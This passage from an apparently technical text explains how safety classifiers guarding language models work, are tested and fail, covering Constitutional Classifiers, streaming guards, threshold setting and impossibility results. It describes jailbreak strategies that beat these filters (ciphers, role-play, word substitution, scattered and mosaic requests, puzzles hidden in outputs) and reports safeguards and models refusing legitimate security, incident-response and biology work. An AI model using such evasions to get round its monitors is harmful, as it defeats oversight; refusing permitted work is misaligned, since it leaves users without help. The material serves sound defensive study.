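The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the beginning could make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would drive the correction. The maximum matches how the classifier works in use, where one high score stops the answer even if later scores would be low. Suppose a harmless answer gets the scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With ω = 0, the third token adds 0.22 to the loss. With ω = 1, it adds 1.20, because the loss uses the earlier 0.7 instead of 0.2, so training penalises a brief false alarm again at every later token.

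Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier that outputs its verdict in words is more accurate than one with an added layer. They used the first design for the input classifier but chose the added layer for the output classifier because it makes streaming simpler.

The code that stops the server from sending text when the score passes the threshold needs testing too. During the red-teaming (attacks by people hired or invited to find weaknesses), one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a bug that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

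### What the classifiers stopped and what they cost

The main automated test used 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% against the same model with both classifiers. Sharma and colleagues mainly judged complete answers in this test, so they separately checked what a user would have seen before the output classifier stopped the text. Harmful information had already appeared in 1.17% of the attempts.

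On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People who ask about chemistry would notice the classifiers more. In a set of ordinary chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Larger classifiers made fewer false flags.

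The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but checking the output accounted for less than one percentage point of that increase. This is because both classifiers were built on the same smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average conversation in the estimate had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of output.

People had tested the earlier prototype for about two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants could earn up to $15,000 by using one strategy to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and none contained more than five answers with full detail. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so we can infer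 little from this result about a classifier that a company could use.

In a sample of the participants' prompts, about 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the sampled attacks that got past the input classifier.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing sensitive words with harmless ones.

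The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company could normally update them after seeing new attacks. Still, the system had done very well in automated tests, and participants broke it within a week.

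The software developer Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a strategy that works on only some of the questions also reveals gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with full information and 50% of the time with half the detail. If an attacker gets full information for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, the average chance of success per step is 77%. The chance of completing ten steps then falls from about 60% to 7%.

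That calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and the attacker cannot recover from a mistake by asking again. If an attacker lacks the knowledge for only one step, a jailbreak that works on that step may be enough. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for harms that depend on a single missing piece of information.

### Why a fragment is hard to judge

A streaming classifier has to judge an answer before it is finished. An answer that begins by naming what someone would need to make a compound may turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two errors that only a streaming classifier can make. It can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or it can stop a harmful answer after the user has read the important part. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming classifiers also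 stop too many harmless answers on sensitive subjects and are weaker against jailbreaks, because they see less context than classifiers that read the whole answer.

Constitutional Classifiers trains its classifier to forecast whether the full answer will be harmful. Suppose 30% of the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful. The loss at that point is lowest when the classifier gives the opening a score of 0.3, whatever the opening itself contains. A threshold of 0.5 would let all these answers continue past the opening, while a threshold of 0.2 would stop them all, including the 70% that are harmless. This training can let the system stop an answer before anything harmful appears, but it also teaches the classifier to treat some harmless openings as signs of harm.

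Developers can instead label the point where the harm begins. In HaloGuard's training data, every token before that point is labeled safe, and every token from that point on is labeled unsafe. Tokens near the change get three to five times the normal weight so that the classifier learns when to react. Labeling individual tokens takes work, and *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers already labeled this way. It also explains why a guard built for complete answers is a poor substitute. Such a guard judges better with more text, so it tends to stop a partial answer late.

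For Qwen3Guard's streaming version, Alibaba's Qwen team located the harmful point automatically. Lenin and colleagues say the team sampled continuations from every point in a harmful answer and looked for the first point after which most were unsafe. A language model then confirmed the choice. This point can come before the first harmful word, so the label is still partly a forecast.

That may explain a finding in *NExT-Guard* (2026), where people marked the first harmful token in 300 answers. The streaming Qwen3Guard and another guard with token labels both tended to stop before that token. *NExT-Guard* suggests instead that the guards react to keywords and fit their training data too closely.

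A classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer can learn to ignore the answer. In HaloGuard's first training set, about 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone was often enough to predict the label. To test for this, Lenin and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. After the first round of training, the classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

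They then added 106,043 answers in matched pairs, and about half of the harmful answers began harmlessly. Both answers in a pair had to come from the same language model. In an earlier attempt, the paired answers came from different models, and accuracy on the pairs rose to 88% while scores on public benchmarks hardly changed, probably because the classifier had learned to distinguish the two models' writing styles.

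Training on the new pairs alone made the classifier worse on the benchmarks, but averaging its weights with those of the original improved it. The average F1 score over six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

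The improvement is probably somewhat smaller on new data, because Lenin and colleagues chose the additional training examples partly by studying the classifier's mistakes on these same benchmarks. They kept the benchmark answers out of the training data, but the new examples still targeted the same kinds of mistakes.

### Choosing an openly available guard

A builder can also download a ready-made guard model, such as Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The table gives average F1 scores that Lenin and colleagues compiled, mostly from other groups' publications. The English scores cover six benchmarks of harmful and harmless answers, and the multilingual scores cover one benchmark in 17 languages.

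| Guard | What it reads | When it decides | F1, English | F1, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | A prompt or an answer, checked against a list of risks | Once the answer is complete | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| Granite Guardian | A prompt or an answer, checked against one chosen risk | When the operator submits a text | Not compared | Not compared |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | The text and a policy that the operator writes | Once the answer is complete | 80.9 | 80.0 |
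| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | The conversation and the complete answer | Once the answer is complete | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | The prompt and the answer so far | At every token | 80.4 | 75.8 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | The prompt and the answer so far | At every token | 83.6 | 83.1 |

The two versions of Qwen3Guard are the most useful comparison because they have the same developer and size. Deciding at every token lowers the score by about three points in English and two in the multilingual test. HaloGuard's multilingual score is from a separate version, which has an advantage because its training data comes from the same project as the benchmark. The multilingual score for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from a slightly different sample.

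Differences of a few points mean little because the benchmarks use different standards for what is harmful. Llama Guard 4 scores 88.9 on one benchmark and 42.5 on another. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy.

Qwen3Guard handles such disagreements with a third label, "controversial", for content that only some operators would want to block. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applying the label wherever the models' classifications conflicted. Operators can then count controversial answers as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode. On the benchmark where Llama Guard 4 scored 42.5, the 8B model for complete answers scores 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2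 in loose mode. This 6.3-point difference is larger than the change in score from switching to streaming.

gpt-oss-safeguard goes further and lets the operator change the written policy without retraining. This suits a service with unusual rules, but the operator has to hold back the answer until the check is finished. Granite Guardian answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a risk is present, and the operator can set a threshold on the probability of "Yes". *Granite Guardian* (2024) warns that custom risk definitions need testing and that the developers trained and tested the original models in English. A later version did well on long harmful prefills, as an earlier section showed.

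Guards may also have to check the long, informal reasoning that many models write before their answers. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3 on such text and the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 84.0. The Qwen team created this test, so its guard may have had an advantage.

A small streaming guard can check an answer without slowing it down. HaloGuard scores one token while the main model is writing the next, so it delays the answer only if it is slower than the main model. It took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when checking 64 answers at once on one high-end graphics processor. However, it missed 30.1% of the harmful answers on WildGuardTest, a benchmark that includes adversarial prompts, which is a serious weakness that its average does not show.

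### What the text alone cannot reveal

Better training cannot solve every problem, because the harm in an answer may depend on something outside its text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue on this basis that no filter can reliably enforce a rule about meaning. One of their arguments is that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, for example as a virus.

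The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly cover real ones. It also does not rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it cannot confirm is safe, though such a filter would block many harmless programs too. They argue that checking what a program does remains very difficult in practice, as the long struggle to detect malware shows.

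Encoded text leads to a stronger result that also holds for answers of limited length. If the user can decode a text, the encoded version is as harmful as the original. Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and the policy forbids D. If a user tells the model to swap A and D, the user will read A as D, so a filter that sees only the answer must block A too. The user could also swap D with B or C, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

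This proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter does not know which one the user has chosen. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes. Attackers also rarely know exactly which answers a filter allows, so they tend to use general ciphers, and the result often looks like nonsense, which a filter can block. Sharma and colleagues instructed a language model in one of their comparison systems to flag every answer written in a cipher, whatever it contained.

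Harmless words substituted for sensitive ones are harder to block because the answer still reads like normal text. But Glukhov and colleagues note that their strict impossibility result does not apply to a filter that also has access to the prompt. The next section covers classifiers that evaluate the prompt and the answer together.

Checking the prompt does not help when every request is harmless on its own. A user could ask for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and then assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues call such attacks mosaic prompts. In their most extreme example, the filter permits only two replies, and the user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests. The model would also have to work out the same hidden text every time, which is unlikely if it samples its answers randomly.

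More practical versions require the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so they are more useful to someone with some expertise than to a beginner, although the model might also explain the structure. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can rule them out, but an operator can monitor a user's requests across conversations and restrict sensitive abilities to trusted users. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing such measures from computer security.

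Some filters fail even if they see both the prompt and the answer and have more computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed series of steps to solve. A well-known puzzle asks for:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and repeatedly square the result and take the remainder, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. For example, if n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten rounds of squaring give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 immediately. With large primes and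 a large t, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

For the proof, Ball and colleagues construct a model that hides a puzzle in its random word choices. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the model's answers from those of a harmless model. The researchers define the harm of an answer by the message inside the puzzle. This represents harm that appears only in an answer's long-term effects, as with a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

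The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally consider plausible, and that determining the harm can take far longer than the filter can run. It proves that some combination of model and harm defeats every efficient filter, but it does not show that any existing model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every model and every kind of harm, but it does not rule out a classifier that recognises readable weapon instructions. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, holds in the worst case.

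*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, adds small experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and three models modified to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts, and then 59% to 67% of the answers to those prompts. ShieldGemma, a small guard from Google, let through 79% of the prompts and 83% to 90% of the answers. Encoding the prompts raised the share that Llama Guard 2 let through to between 66% and 88%.

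These figures show that older guards often miss jailbreak prompts, especially encoded ones, but they are weaker evidence about output filters because the output rates count every answer that passed, harmful or not. The answers also contained no hidden puzzles, so the experiments do not test the theorem about outputs.

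## Judging answers in context at low cost

The first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately, so they could not detect harm that appears only when the two are read together. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, gives one classifier both texts. This required more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce it.

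### What separate checks miss

In further tests, the older design sometimes missed answers in which innocent words stood for sensitive ones. It also missed harmful requests that an attacker had scattered in pieces through a long harmless text for the model to reassemble.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much such tricks worsen the answers by testing Claude Opus 4 on the GPQA Diamond science questions with two strategies, each of which split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first strategy and to 49% with the second. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first strategy and about half with the second.

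Someone following instructions from such a model would therefore get many details wrong. But the difference between the two strategies suggests that a disguise need not ruin the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage. Neither strategy used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy that kind of attack loses.

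### Reading the prompt and the answer together

An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. It caches its earlier computation so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each batch.

This should help against both weaknesses. When the model reassembles a scattered request, the result often resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. An innocent word that stands for a dangerous one is also easier to recognise next to the text that set up the code.

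The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave it the answer as well as the input. This increased the compute needed for checking by 50%, because the older system had checked answers with a smaller model.

A classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer may rely too heavily on the prompt, as an early version of HaloGuard did. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) reports a small experiment that probably shows the same fault. A classifier scored each answer together with its prompt, and the system replaced any answer that scored 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal. The same classifier then scored the results and still counted 44% of 50 malware prompts as successful attacks. The system had already replaced every answer the classifier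 flagged, so most of these "successes" were probably refusals flagged because of the prompt. A builder can check for this fault by running the classifier on refusals to harmful requests, which it should not flag.

To compare the old and new designs, Anthropic paid people to attack both. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against key points taken from an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half the unprotected model's detail on more than five of the eight questions.

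Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system with 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier with 226,000. Four of the attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the participants. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the costlier check

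A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier check. Its average cost per exchange is:

C = c₁ + e · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute that the first and second checks use per exchange, and e is the share of traffic that the first check escalates. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first classifier accounts for 0.33 of this, or 77%.

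The cascade therefore uses less than half the compute of running the second classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction, 5.4-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. But the updated second classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

The first classifier can raise many false alarms because an escalated exchange continues as normal unless the second classifier also flags it. Cunningham and colleagues set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone, while the first escalated about 10% of traffic. The second classifier never receives the attacks that the first one misses, so if each catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%. For this reason, they set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected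 in earlier red-teaming.

By the same formula, halving the share of escalated traffic would reduce the total cost by about 12%, while halving the cost of the first check would reduce it by about 38%.

### The production probe

The final system uses a linear probe as its first check, which adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

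To smooth out brief spikes, training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens. If zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b is the raw score at token t, before the sigmoid, the smoothed score is:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −3. The average is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% probability of harm. Without smoothing, that one token would give a probability above 99.9%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked worse. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average like TrajGuard's, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

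The second change concerns the loss. Each exchange has a single label y, as in the first Constitutional Classifiers, so ordinary training would again raise the scores of harmless openings that sometimes lead to harm. The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The function ℓ penalises a wrong probability just as the first output classifier's loss does. The sums start at the 16th token, when the first full window is available. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

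Suppose an answer has three smoothed scores, −4, −4 and 3. The third gets 99.8% of the weight. If the answer is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.06, so training does little to raise the low scores of the harmless opening. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.70, mostly because of that opening. If the answer is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 1.03 for equal weights. A confident false alarm therefore adds a large loss in training, and it also does harm in use, where one flag stops the answer.

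Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of the two cascade classifiers and almost as many as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most. A probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers let through more. The running-maximum method from the first Constitutional Classifiers did worse than the new loss.

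The test used stored attacks, so nobody was adjusting prompts to get past this probe. An attack also counted as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is one reason not to rely on it alone for refusals.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores on attacks agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, so each could catch some of what the other missed. The production system escalates an exchange when the probe's score passes a threshold, and then combines both raw scores:

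z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the cut-off were 0 and the probe gave an exchange a score of 2, the classifier would have to score the exchange below about −2.4 to clear it. The probe's score therefore still affects the decision after escalation, whereas TrajGuard's judge could override its activation monitor.

### Comparing the four systems

During December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which scored exchanges without blocking them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the full system with the three earlier designs.

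| System | Protected model in the attack tests | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, older system = 100% | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
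| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost. As a share of the cost of running the protected model, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figure at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

In the newer tests, the final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the older design. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less traffic than the final system. These rates include all refusals, so some of the blocked exchanges may have been harmful.

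A single vulnerability in 198,000 queries proves little about the production system's robustness. At the older system's rate, that many queries would yield an average of 13 ÷ 695 × 198 = 3.7 vulnerabilities. If they turn up independently, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is:

P(0 or 1) = e^(−3.7) · (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

A system no better than the old one would therefore produce a result this good about one time in eight. A system with the exchange classifier's rate would do so about 48% of the time, so the test cannot show that the probe improved on that classifier. A participant who finds one vulnerability can reuse the idea to find others, so the discoveries probably aren't independent, which makes the result even less certain.

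There is better evidence that reading the exchange as a whole helps. Together, the three systems that do so had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. At the older system's rate, they would have had about 19. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates, a gap that large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time.

The tests differed, though. The protected model changed, which Cunningham and colleagues argue matters little because the classifiers provide most of the robustness. From the two-stage cascade onwards, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000, and put more of the money towards universal attacks. Better information and rewards should have made attacks more successful, so the rates may understate the strength of the later systems. The new questions could have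 shifted the results in either direction.

Bounty results also depend on who takes part. No participant found an attack that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, but that result also depends on who took part.

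### Setting the threshold

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million exchanges. The share of correct flags depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 90 of them. The other 410 flags are false, so only 18% are correct. If just 10 exchanges are harmful and the classifier catches 9, fewer than 2% of the 500 flags are correct, even though the classifier still catches 90% of harmful exchanges.

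Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The table uses invented figures for a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked | Flag rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 130 | 0.02% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 90 | 410 | 0.05% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 97 | 1,903 | 0.20% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks 14 more harmless exchanges for each additional harmful one caught, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.4 blocks 213 more for each. The lower setting makes sense only if missing one harmful exchange is worse than 213 false refusals, which may well be true for biological weapons but is hardly true for insults.

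Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds from a limit on refusals. The builder runs the classifier on ordinary conversations, takes the highest score in each, and chooses the threshold that only the permitted share of conversations exceeds. The attack success rate at that threshold measures how well the classifier stops attacks within the limit. Setting a threshold accurately for a low limit takes a lot of data. At 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about 5 flags, and chance could easily make that 2 or 8. About 200,000 conversations would give 100 flags and an error of around 10%.

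Small attack sets cause similar trouble. In Abdulkadir's study, 38% of malware attacks succeeded against a filter with a threshold of 0.8, compared with 44% at a threshold of 0.5. This could not happen if both thresholds were applied to the same answers, because any answer blocked at 0.8 would also be blocked at 0.5. But the model wrote new answers for each run, and with 50 prompts the difference was three answers.

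Flag rates also depend on whether they are measured per exchange or per session. If a session contained 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a flag rate of 0.05% per exchange would interrupt about 1% of sessions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.05% of exchanges, both because it counts sessions and because Fable 5's classifiers cover far more than weapons, including much of cybersecurity and, at launch, most of biology and chemistry.

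Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests to Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. A larger margin lets fewer harmful requests through, and an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material that is not very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

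Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better training data can reduce both. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. After retraining on new data, the classifier triggered about 85% less often on biology, and Anthropic found that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these the classifier missed before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

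A check that only flags conversations can use a much lower threshold than one that blocks responses. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a check of this kind that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation for misuse, and Claude replies with a brief rating. The conversation is already in the model's cache, so this takes little extra computation. On Claude Fable 5, the ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. That would be far too many if each led to a refusal, but it may be manageable if a second automated check sorts the flagged conversations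 before people review any. Because the detection rates are measured against another classifier, they don't account for misuse that both miss.

### What false refusals cost

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using leading models through commercial interfaces. The attacker had no usage policy to follow, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the responders' requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

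Hugging Face does not name the providers or say whether the models themselves or separate classifiers refused. It says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Still, the account shows how a classifier that reads the context can block a legitimate user's request, because evidence from an attack contains the same commands as the attack.

Classifiers can block requests that a written policy treats as acceptable. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as penetration testing, lower-risk work such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools already find, and benign work. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign, but accepts that its safety margin will sometimes lead the classifiers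 to block them. It also expects to allow many lower-risk requests, but blocks a large fraction of them.

The margin can also affect work unrelated to the forbidden subject. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's results for both models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks whose listed subjects include physics simulation and formal proofs but not cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. The standard error is about two points for each model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

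Anthropic passes flagged requests to a less capable model, so at least in its own apps, a user whose harmless question is flagged by mistake gets a weaker answer instead of none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this complicated testing of Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done a task. Through the programming interface, a flagged request was refused unless the tester had set up a fallback.

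The fallback model also has to be secure. In one of Anthropic's attack tests, quoted by paddo, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback, and every successful attack came from an answer the fallback wrote, with none from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 wrote itself. The comparison is partly unfair because the fallback received the requests that looked most dangerous, but an operator should still test the whole system, including the fallback.

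A classifier that reads the context can raise the same false alarm repeatedly. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the checks cover files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never wrote can trigger them. A user who switches back to Fable 5 may be flagged again while the original request remains in the conversation. Mistakes can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for requests that a biology classifier blocks before the model writes anything. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. Requests that the cyber classifier blocks at that stage are free.

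Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, calls the disadvantage of being blocked a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse.

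Anthropic expected some users of Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, to see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. But Anthropic writes in the model's system card that it has kept a wider safety margin because the model has greater cyber abilities, and that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

Explaining the purpose of a request may not help. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems. The models refused or gave only evasive help on 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. It was 21.8% when users said they were authorised and 11.6% when they did not. Removing that statement from the prompts that included it lowered their rate to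 13.7%.

The models themselves made these refusals, and newer models may behave differently. But a classifier has the same difficulty, because an attacker can also claim to be authorised, and nothing in the conversation shows whether the claim is true.

Information about the account can help in judging an answer. In the earlier example, where 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, 18% of flags were correct. If only one exchange in a million were harmful among verified security staff, about 0.2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, which would justify a much higher threshold for that group. Anthropic runs a verification programme for defensive security work on its Opus models, and says it is also considering signals of how trustworthy an account is for Opus 5 and 5.5. A verification programme helps only those who join before they need it. Hugging Face advises defenders to have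 a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

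## Restricting the system to a permitted set of outputs

An operator whose system does only a few things can define what the system may output and block everything else, instead of relying on a classifier, which has to recognise harmful text in whatever form an attacker gives it. A short list is enough for a system with four possible replies, but for a medical chatbot that writes its own answers, the operator needs a statistical model of what medical answers look like.

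### Masking forbidden tokens

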